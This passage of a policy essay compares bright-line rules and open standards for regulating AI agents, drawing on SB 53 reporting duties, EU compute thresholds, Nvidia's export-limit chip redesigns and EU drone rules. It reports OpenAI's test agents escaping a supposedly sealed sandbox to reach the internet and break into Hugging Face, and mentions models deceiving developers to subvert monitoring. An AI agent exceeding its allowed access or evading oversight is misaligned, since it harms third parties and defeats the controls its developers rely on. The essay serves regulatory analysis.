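| OpenAI's agents | Isolated apart from one internal service | Internet, Hugging Face and OpenAI's own cluster | The facts are wrong, and the test ignores indirect connections |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Internet | Internet | It doesn't; the agent lands in the strict tier |

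Errors of fact also weaken the case for paying for careful judgement. In the earlier cost example, the capability rule missed 20% of hazardous agents and the open standard missed 10%. Suppose false descriptions make a fifth of the hazardous agents look harmless, and nobody checks the descriptions. The rule then misses 36% and the standard 28%. The standard's savings from missing fewer hazards fall from 25 million to 20 million euros, but classifying agents under it still costs 145 million more than under the rule. A check that caught every false description would be worth up to 4,000 euros per agent under the rule and 4,500 under the standard.

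A legislator also has to decide who bears the risk of an honest mistake. If the tier depends on what an agent can actually reach, a company breaks the law even when it had good reason to think the sandbox was sealed. That is harsh, but it gives the company a strong incentive to check its contractors' work. If the tier instead depends on what the company reasonably believed, officials must decide whether Anthropic should have inspected its partner's setup, so applying the bright-line test requires applying an open standard.

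### Testing before release

A tier that begins at market release would have missed the model that did most of the damage, since OpenAI never meant to sell it. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A release-based tier would therefore also start too late, because it would not cover a model until those protections were in place.

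This gap may widen. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect AI developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often using versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones. They want transparency laws to focus less on release and more on models that the public can't use.

Regulators can't apply every strict duty earlier, though. A developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, so a rule requiring test results before any testing would be circular. Secure containment, live monitoring and regular reports make more sense at this stage. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports partly because a deadline tied to release encourages companies to rush their assessments.

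California's law on the most advanced models, *SB 53*, already requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the developer writes the assessment, so its mistaken belief about a sandbox can end up in the summary. Arnold and Llerena add that companies have a reason to assess less if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum content.

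### Incident reports as a check on classification

When an agent reaches a system that its developer said it couldn't, the developer has misdescribed the agent, and the regulator may have put it in the wrong tier. An incident report can reveal the mistake. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

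The Hugging Face break-in arguably fell outside all three laws, which share one definition. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

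Even the exception for evaluations is disputed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. They think the catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet. An official from the California office that receives the reports told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

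The reporting duties therefore added almost nothing in this case, and the public depended on voluntary disclosure. That disclosure was valuable, since Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after reading about OpenAI's. A regulator can't count on victims to report such break-ins. Two of the three organisations affected by Anthropic's first three cases hadn't noticed anything when the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third.

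When disclosure is voluntary, a company can also limit what outsiders examine. METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups that investigated the OpenAI case, agreed to study only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Mission Local points out that OpenAI had detected irregular activity well before those 18 days began.

A simpler trigger would require a report whenever an agent gains access beyond its declared limits, whether or not it does harm. OpenAI staff saw this happen in late May. With a 15-day deadline, the state would have known by about mid-June, roughly a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The same trigger would not have led to a report on Anthropic's incidents before July, because nobody had noticed them until then.

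It might also produce a lot of paperwork. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, which found nothing as serious beyond the same four incidents. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth. A legislator could use a bright line to define which incidents companies must log and leave the choice of which to investigate to judgement.

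*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself wants SB 53, a California law, amended "to expand safeguards". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy and concludes that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

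On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in that the state's reporting rules did not cover. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments while assuring the public that the experiments are under strict control, and that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

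Bonta argues that this conduct is a public nuisance and wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI credited its own security monitoring in its August account.

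Public nuisance is an open standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court decides what the law required only after the company has acted. Here, the court would decide what safeguards a test of hacking skills needed in July 2026. This lets the state challenge conduct that its reporting law didn't cover, including the use of a model that OpenAI never released. An honest belief that the sandbox was sealed may not be a sufficient defence, because the state argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

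The drawback is uncertainty for everyone else. The warnings from May and June look more obvious in a complaint than they did to the people on call, and a court may find it hard to allow for that. Other developers also can't tell from the complaint whether they may rely on a contractor's assurance that a test environment is offline. A reasoned judgment could answer such questions for the whole industry, but a settlement might bind only OpenAI.

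## Numerical thresholds for AI models and chips

SB 53, the California law whose reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, applies only to developers that have used more than a set amount of computing power on a model. EU and New York legislators have set similar thresholds, and US officials use numerical limits to decide which AI chips need an export licence. A number leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "executes transactions", so these rules show how well a very bright line can work.

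### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For language models, engineers usually estimate it with a simple formula:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would take about five weeks to perform them.

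That model would just exceed the European Union's threshold. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie most agents. The law presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. The Commission's *Recital 111* page defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with high impact capabilities counts as one with "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

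Legislators chose compute largely because developers have to estimate it when they budget for training, so they can report it to the regulator before the model exists. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the regulator within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote at the request of the state's governor, compares compute with other possible measures. The report sorts thresholds into four kinds, each of which has an equivalent for agents:

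| What the threshold measures | Example for models | When the developer knows | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | At any time | Revenue of the firm running the agent |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training | Monthly cost of running the agent |
| The model | Score on a test of hacking skill | After training | Score on the same test, with the agent's tools |
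| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Number of users, or money moved |

A legislator can't expect a developer to follow special rules for its training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules apply to it.

Large training runs are also hard to hide, because thousands of chips need a building, a lot of electricity and often a cloud company that keeps records. But Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can verify the figure only if someone monitors those facilities. They warn that a law can fail if each firm decides for itself whether it is covered, as happened with an earlier New York law on AI. A test based on an agent's declared tools would have the same weakness.

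### Arguing a model out, or bringing one in

The EU's threshold creates a rebuttable presumption. When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two grounds: the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or it poses no systemic risk for some other reason.

If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it notifies the provider of its decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider therefore can't use a weak argument to delay the duties, though one with a harmless model has to meet all of them while it waits.

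The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists what the Commission must consider: the model's parameters, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its reach in the EU market and its number of registered users. The test results include the model's "level of autonomy" and "the tools it has access to".

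The annex gives no weights to the items on this list, so it is the kind of list that Diver criticised in the pilot example. It does contain one more bright line, a presumption that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. A designated provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

The European Commission says in its guidance on agents that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This is the closest the EU's rules for models come to a capability test for agents. The criterion would be awkward to apply because customers connect different tools to the same model. The Commission would have to decide whether to count the tools that the provider supplies, those that the model can operate, or those that customers use.

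LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority, so providers may wait some time for clarity on those criteria. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for what regulators don't know about these models. That criticism applies better to the criteria in the annex than to the compute threshold, because a firm can calculate whether its model has passed 10^25 floating-point operations but not how the Commission would weigh moderate autonomy against 8,000 business users.

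### How well compute tracks capability

More compute generally produces a more capable model if everything else stays the same. But Bommasani and colleagues note that developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a fixed number of operations yields a more capable model each year. Image, video and text models also need very different amounts of compute.

A compute threshold can exclude a highly capable model. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that rivalled leading American models of the time. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

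Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, widens the gap. Suppose the large model has 200 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Generating a trillion tokens of answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^23 operations. If training the small model on them takes another 2 × 10^24, the total is 2.4 × 10^24, far below the threshold, even though the small model may have gained much of the large one's knowledge.

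Recital 111 covers part of this. It counts the compute developers use to generate artificial training data and for any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) before release. But it doesn't mention the compute that went into the large model, which makes up most of the total in this example.

Developers have also shifted computing from training to use. A model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or if software runs it a hundred times and picks the best answer. The EU's total covers only work done before deployment, so a customer can make an agent considerably more capable without adding to that total. Tools have a similar effect, since a model that can run and correct its own code may complete tasks it would otherwise fail.

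Changes made by other companies rarely trigger a provider's obligations either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the threshold, that is over 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. Removing a model's trained refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

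Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General-Purpose AI Model Providers* reports that the Commission's guidelines call compute an imperfect measure but the most suitable one at present. If the aim is to pick out the most advanced models, as the European Commission says in another set of answers, the 10^25 threshold becomes too broad as developers build larger models. A higher threshold would correct this but would miss more models that could do serious damage, and even 10^25 will miss more of them as training grows more efficient.

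Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, and Article 51 obliges it to do so when necessary. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in July, days before the Commission gained the power to fine providers.

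### California and New York

California's legislators set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and added a revenue test. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. Developers that exceed only the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing a shorter transparency report.

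The revenue test protects start-ups, but it has little to do with danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid most of the law. Three months before the governor signed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues advised against general company-size thresholds because small firms, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. A size test may also catch a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this second problem because a developer must also exceed the compute threshold.

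New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that it also covered models distilled from these if the distillation cost more than $5 million, and that California's law has no explicit equivalent. The distillation clause addressed one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold.

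According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed amendments in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California on which models it covers, so it probably no longer singles out distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that legislators adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

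Matching definitions reduce companies' compliance costs because they can work out once whether both laws apply. But if one state's threshold misses a model, the other's will too.

The states differ from the EU in how their thresholds can be changed. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and, from 2027, advise the legislature on them. California Legislature documents describe this only as guidance, so lawmakers would have to pass an amendment to change the threshold. New York has given its financial regulator broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act.

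Bommasani and colleagues go further and recommend that governments be able to replace the measure itself, because raising a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 wouldn't help if compute no longer predicted risk. They conclude that compute should not be used alone and may work best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. They think tests of dangerous skills and data on real-world use suit the purpose of safety laws better, but nobody has settled which tests to trust, and developers of freely downloadable models may not know who uses their models.

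### The same model in four agents

A compute threshold classifies models, and all four test agents could run on the same model. If that model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the EU would require the same tests and reports from its provider whether a customer used it to buy washing-up liquid or gave it write access to a company network. A compute threshold therefore can't place the shopping agent and the coding agent in different oversight tiers when both run on the same model.

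The provider's duties can still make both agents safer. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some protections, such as preventing a model from repeating sensitive training data, work better in the model than in each product built on it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers also requires them to test models with tools, as parts of agents.

But Gardhouse and colleagues add that providers can't foresee every risk that arises from a particular combination of tools and surroundings. The code names four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The coding agent is relevant to at least one of these. A wrong medication dose or a fraudulent invoice would usually be too small to count as a systemic risk, even though it could seriously harm the patient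 or ruin the firm.

If a legislator used model compute to sort agents, firms could also switch models to get below the threshold. The maker of the payment agent could replace its model with a smaller, distilled one without changing the agent's tools, its bank access or the inattentive employee. The smaller model might be worse at hacking but might make more mistakes with invoices.

### Nvidia's chips and the export limits

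Chip export controls have a longer record of companies designing products to stay just below a threshold. The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely to limit its military use of AI. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department published limits on chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

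Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which has the same score but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it did the same with the H800, a modified version of its newer H100.

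| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position when introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2 | Predates the 2022 limits, which caught it |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2 | Below the 2022 limits |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Above the 2022 limits |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | Below the 2022 limits |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4 | Below the 2023 limits |

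Officials had a good reason to measure data exchange, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. But a chip needed a US licence only if it met both the processing-power and data-exchange thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing a chip's connections while keeping all its processing power. Nvidia designed the H800 this way, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, a model that fell below the EU's compute threshold.

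On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange condition. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it exchanged data. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, officials added a measure of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring from 1,600 up to 2,400 was exempt only if its density was below 3.2.

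Within weeks, industry analysts described Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20. It scores 2,368, with a density of about 2.9. Nvidia cut processing power much more than it had for the A800, leaving the H20 with only about 15% of the H100's. But it gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. When a trained model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 is much better at running models than its score suggests. The 2023 limits didn't measure memory speed, just as the EU's threshold doesn't measure the computing that a model uses after release.

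In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies against redesigning a chip to get around the threshold: "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not restrict Nvidia's H20 chip until 9 April 2025, when it told the company that the chip needed a licence because of its memory and connection speeds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

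The government loosened its policy in the summer of 2025, when it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider exports to China case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That range includes Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. Exporters must also meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States and a cap on the volume shipped to China. Officials kept a numerical threshold but used it to decide which applications to review individually, much as Bommasani and colleagues suggest for training compute.

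### What made redesign quick

Nvidia met the limits each time by modifying an existing design. The A100 has 12 links to other chips, and the A800 is essentially the same chip with eight of them working. The H20 uses the H100's basic design with much of its processing circuitry switched off. Because the limits were exact, engineers knew how much to remove. The company also had early warning, since the government had told it in August 2022 that the A100 would need a licence. The effort was well worth it because China had been providing a fifth or more of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

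The regulator was much slower, taking a year to close the gap that allowed the A800 and almost 18 months to restrict the H20. In the meantime, Chinese companies legally bought a great many of the redesigned chips. The limits also became harder to understand, as two numbers grew into a set of scores and densities with exceptions. They even covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China in December 2023.

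Still, the redesigns lowered the risk somewhat, giving Chinese developers slower connections in one generation and far less processing power in the next. The 2023 limits worked better because they were based on processing power, which buyers would miss more than connection speed. Capability tests for agents would benefit from the same approach, which the Rule of Two already uses.

Agents would be easier to reconfigure than chips, though. Nvidia needed weeks or months to manufacture the A800, and buyers can't normally restore its missing links. A developer can remove a payment tool from an agent's list in minutes, and a customer can put it back after the regulator has classified the agent. If officials needed a year to amend a test for agents, firms could go through dozens of designs in that time.

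A firm would gain far less from avoiding strict duties than Nvidia did from its chips. In the earlier cost example, those duties cost 20,000 euros per agent, whereas billions of dollars in sales depended on the H20. But avoiding the duties might take only an afternoon's work, and the agent might still be able to do everything it did before. The A800 exchanged data a third more slowly than the chip it replaced, while an agent without a payment tool could make the same purchases through a web browser.

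## Drone rules and the 250-gram line

Drone makers, like Nvidia, have built products to fall just under a legal limit, in their case a weight of 250 grams. A lighter drone does less damage when it hits someone, so this kind of redesign can serve the regulator's purpose. Europe's drone rules are a mixed scheme, in which simple limits cover ordinary flights and officials assess riskier ones individually.

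### Three categories of flight

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sorts drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights, the least risky, need no permission in advance. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, fly no higher than 120 metres and stay within the pilot's sight. A flight that breaks one of these limits normally falls into the "specific" category, where the operator must assess the risks and get an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those with passengers, and its rules are much like those for conventional aircraft.

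The categories apply to flights rather than drones. A two-kilogram drone filming an empty field is in the open category while its pilot can see it and in the specific category once it flies out of sight. A law for agents could likewise classify each use of a coding agent instead of the agent itself.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, allows "automatic" drones in the open category but not "autonomous" ones. An automatic drone can follow a programmed route, but its pilot must be able to take control if something unexpected happens.

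### Where 250 grams came from

In October 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a task force of 25 organisations, including airline pilots, retailers and the Chinese drone maker DJI, which drones people should have to register. According to Avionics Today's *FAA Task Force Recommends UAS Registration Requirements* (2015), officials acted partly because pilots were seeing more drones.

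The UAS Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) explains how the group chose the 250-gram line after three days of meetings. Members considered speed, cameras, autonomous flight and the ability to fly out of sight, but settled on mass because owners could easily understand and apply it. They then estimated how dangerous a falling drone would be.

A falling object stops accelerating when air resistance equals its weight. The task force assumed a drone measuring 10 by 20 centimetres and found that at 250 grams it would reach about 25 metres per second and hit the ground with roughly 80 joules of energy. A British military study had put the chance of death at 30% when an object with that energy strikes someone's head. The task force used this figure to estimate how often such a drone would kill someone:

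**deaths per flight hour = A × D × F × L ÷ T**

A is the drone's area (0.02 square metres), D is the number of people per square metre in a dense city (0.0039), F is the share of them outdoors and unprotected (0.2), L is the chance that a hit is fatal (0.3), and T is the hours between failures (100). The result is about 4.7 × 10^-8 deaths per flight hour, or less than one death per 20 million flight hours. The task force estimated that the actual risk in general aviation, which includes most private flying, was about a thousand times higher.

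The formula gives little support for a limit of 250 grams. Making a drone heavier without making it larger raises only L, which can't exceed 1. Even a drone that killed everyone it hit would cause about one death per 6 million flight hours, a rate about 300 times lower than general aviation's. The limit therefore depends on the decision to treat 80 joules as acceptable. *Defining a Lowest Risk UAS Category* (2017) points out that the task force was content to leave a class of drones almost unregulated while assuming that they had a 30% chance of killing an unprotected person they struck.

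Some members thought the limit was too low because it would cover toys, while others wanted no exemption at all. The estimate left out collisions with aircraft because there wasn't enough data, although pilots' drone sightings had helped prompt the exercise.

The FAA adopted the 250-gram limit in December 2015. Owners of heavier drones had to fill in an online form, pay $5 and mark their drones with a registration number. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it later that year.

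The task force had agreed on 250 grams for registration only and asked the FAA not to base flight restrictions on it unless safety required that. *Micro UAS Aviation Rulemaking Committee Report Released* (2016) describes how, within five months, another FAA committee proposed the same weight for the lowest of four risk categories for flights over people. The EU also bases flight rules on this weight. Under EASA's *Requirements under the ‘open’ category*, drones of up to 250 grams can fly almost anywhere except over crowds and in zones that a government has restricted.

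### Building to 249 grams

In October 2019 DJI launched the Mavic Mini, a camera drone that weighs 249 grams. Japan's limit at the time was 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery, which cut the flight time from about 30 minutes to 18. UK Dronemap (2026), a website for drone pilots, attributes the Mini series' popularity to being below the 250-gram line.

DJI was plainly aiming for the limits, but the redesign lowered the risk they were meant to control, so it isn't gaming by the earlier definition. On the task force's assumptions, impact energy rises with the square of a drone's mass, because a heavier drone also falls faster. A 249-gram drone therefore hits with about 31% less energy than a 300-gram drone of the same size and shape, and the 199-gram version hits with about 36% less than the 249-gram one.

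The size of the change matters, though. A maker that trims a drone from 251 grams to 249 escapes the same duties but reduces the impact energy by less than 2%. Buyers can also reverse the change. DJI's optional larger battery for the Mini 3 Pro increased the flight time from 34 minutes to 47 but pushed the drone over 250 grams.

The same comparison separates useful from harmful redesign in agents:

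| Redesign | Effect on the harm | How a user could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone goes from 300 grams to 249 | Impact energy falls by about a third | Add weight, such as a bigger battery |
| Drone goes from 251 grams to 249 | Almost none | Add weight |
| Agent loses access to private data | An attacker has less to steal | Restore the access |
| Agent loses its payment tool but keeps a web browser | Almost none, since it can still buy things | No need to |
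| Agent gains an approval button | Depends on whether anyone reads the requests | Click without reading |

A maker's motive is a poor guide to whether its redesign improved safety. An anti-avoidance clause based on motive, like the one in the earlier cost example, would cover the Mavic Mini and would have given DJI less reason to make it so light. Officials applying an anti-avoidance clause to agents should ask whether the redesign made the agent safer, even if the maker only wanted to avoid paperwork.

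### What weight can't show

A 249-gram drone can film into a bedroom window or fly near an airport. Regulators have dealt with these risks mainly by adding other tests alongside the weight limit.

The EU added a camera test to protect privacy. According to EASA's *Who issues the remote pilot competency certificate for the 'open' category*, operators of drones under 250 grams must register if the drone has a camera or other sensor and isn't a toy. The UK's rules derive from the EU's, and in a consultation on them, the UK Civil Aviation Authority called the exclusions for toys ambiguous and proposed more objective criteria.

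The UK replaced those exclusions with a limit of 100 grams. Since 1 January 2026, anyone flying a drone that weighs 100 grams or more has had to pass a free online theory test, which was previously compulsory only from 250 grams. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Getting what you need to fly legally*, the person responsible for the drone must also register if it weighs 250 grams or more, or if it has a camera and weighs at least 100 grams.

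The change could affect up to 500,000 people, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules*. TechRadar's *UK drone laws just changed* says the test takes around 30 minutes, which adds up to about 250,000 hours at most. Each person loses little time, so covering some harmless drones does little damage. The test may also correct a weakness in the other bright lines, which do little, however precise they are, if most people haven't heard of them. In a survey cited in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Review of UK UAS Regulations Opinion and Instructions Document*, only 21% of drone users knew about the 400-foot height limit without prompting.

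Around airports, governments restrict drones by location instead of by product, so a no-fly zone covers a 100-gram drone as well as a 10-kilogram one. Software can help enforce these zones. AVweb's *FAA Drone Recommendations Released* noted in 2015 that DJI was introducing "geofencing", which stops its drones from entering restricted areas.

The EU now wants to lower its weight limit too, for a different reason. After a year of airspace violations, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) proposed registration and remote identification, which broadcasts a drone's owner and location, for drones above 100 grams. According to DroneLife (2026), the plan aims to improve "identification and accountability" of operators and pilots.

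The detailed proposals EASA published on 18 September 2026 would also require training for drones of 100 grams or more and end the separate camera test for registration (Fred, 2026, *Réglementation européenne*). DroneXL (2026) expects the new limit to cover nearly every camera drone in Europe, which would make a camera test largely redundant.

On the US task force's assumptions, a 100-gram drone would hit the ground with only about 13 joules, so the injury calculation can't explain the new 100-gram threshold. The EU still uses weight as a proxy, but now to decide which drones police should be able to trace. An attacker is unlikely to register honestly, although EASA also wants authorities to verify operators' identities. Registration could still help police rule out lawful drones quickly.

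### Assessing a flight step by step

Operators in the specific category usually assess their flights with a method called SORA, short for Specific Operations Risk Assessment. Its target for people on the ground is less than one death per million flight hours. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out ten steps:

1. The operator describes the planned flight.
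2. It works out a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size and top speed and how many people are below.
3. It can lower this class with precautions that make a crash less likely to kill someone. If the class is still above 7, the flight belongs in the certified category.
4. It chooses one of four air risk classes, based on how often the drone would encounter other aircraft.
5. It can lower the air risk class, for instance by restricting where and when the drone flies.
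6. It shows how it will detect and avoid any remaining traffic.
7. It combines the two classes into a level from I to VI, known as the SAIL.
8. It shows how it will keep a stray drone out of neighbouring areas.
9. It meets up to 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, training and human error. A higher SAIL requires stronger proof.
10. It collects the evidence for the authority.

A delivery drone flying over a suburb might start in ground class 6. If a parachute and other precautions lower the class to 4, and the operator shows that the drone will rarely encounter other aircraft, the flight might be at SAIL III, where proof of the drone's safe design consists mostly of declarations. At SAIL IV the designer would need a verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V or VI a type certificate, as for a conventional aircraft.

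SORA is much more exact than an instruction to "assess the risk". An operator can calculate most of the result before applying, which makes much of SORA a complex rule in Kaplow's terms. Officials must still judge how much credit a precaution deserves and whether the evidence is good enough.

Even so, EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) reports that after nearly four years, operators and national authorities wanted ambiguities resolved and some procedures simplified. A draft of the new version attracted 855 comments. Countries still differ on what counts as "atypical" airspace, which affects the air risk class.

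Factual errors can also distort the assessment. Census maps often show shopping and industrial areas as unpopulated because nobody lives there, although they may be crowded at midday. EASA lets authorities assign a high population to such areas and then allow the operator to show that few people will be there during the flight. This works like a rebuttable presumption and gives the operator a reason to collect the missing facts. A regulator could similarly presume that an agent's sandbox has internet access until the developer proves otherwise.

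SORA has gaps too, because it leaves out privacy, security and environmental damage. A flight with excellent safety evidence could still involve filming people in an objectionable way. Authorities may consider such harms separately.

### Routine flights and standard scenarios

Individual assessment takes a lot of work. In a company announcement carried by sUAS News, *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain's First SAIL III Authorization* (2026), the operator says its approval for urban deliveries followed nearly a year of intensive work. Later approvals will probably take less time, since this was the first of its kind in Spain.

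Officials also spend much of their time on easy cases. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA seeks industry feedback on simplifying authorisation rules for low risk operations* quotes EASA as saying about 70% of authorised operations in the specific category take place in towns, within the pilot's sight and at SAIL I or II. EASA reports a general belief that these flights are low-risk and repetitive, yet each needs an assessment, which makes approvals slow and places a heavy burden on authorities and operators.

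EASA tried to relieve this burden in 2019. Its *Standard scenarios for UAS operations in the ‘specific’ category* proposed two standard scenarios, or fixed conditions under which an operator can start flying after just submitting a declaration. One covers flights within sight and the other some flights beyond it. Both require a drone from a special class and control over who is on the ground below, which rules out many ordinary jobs in towns. According to Mobility Alliance's *EASA survey on simplification of 2019/947*, EASA now plans to amend the scenarios and widen the open category, freeing officials to work on more complex flights.

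In the earlier cost example, assessing 10,000 agents individually cost 150 million euros. If 70% of them qualified for a standard scenario that cost 500 euros to check, assessment would cost 48.5 million. The open standard's total cost would drop from 195 million to about 94 million, compared with 136 million for the capability rule. These figures exclude the cost of writing the scenarios and assume that the scenarios sort agents as accurately as individual reviews do. A regulator would also need to review many agents before it knew which cases were routine.

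### A drone-style scheme for agents

An "open" category for agents might have three fixed limits: a cap on total spending, no write access to important systems, and a person who can stop the agent at any time. Agents outside those limits would need an assessment, and a few, such as one controlling a power grid, would need full certification. The four test agents would probably fall as follows:

| Agent | Category | Reason |
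|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Open | Its purchases are small, if the cap covers total spending as well as each order |
| Coding | Specific | It can change a company's systems |
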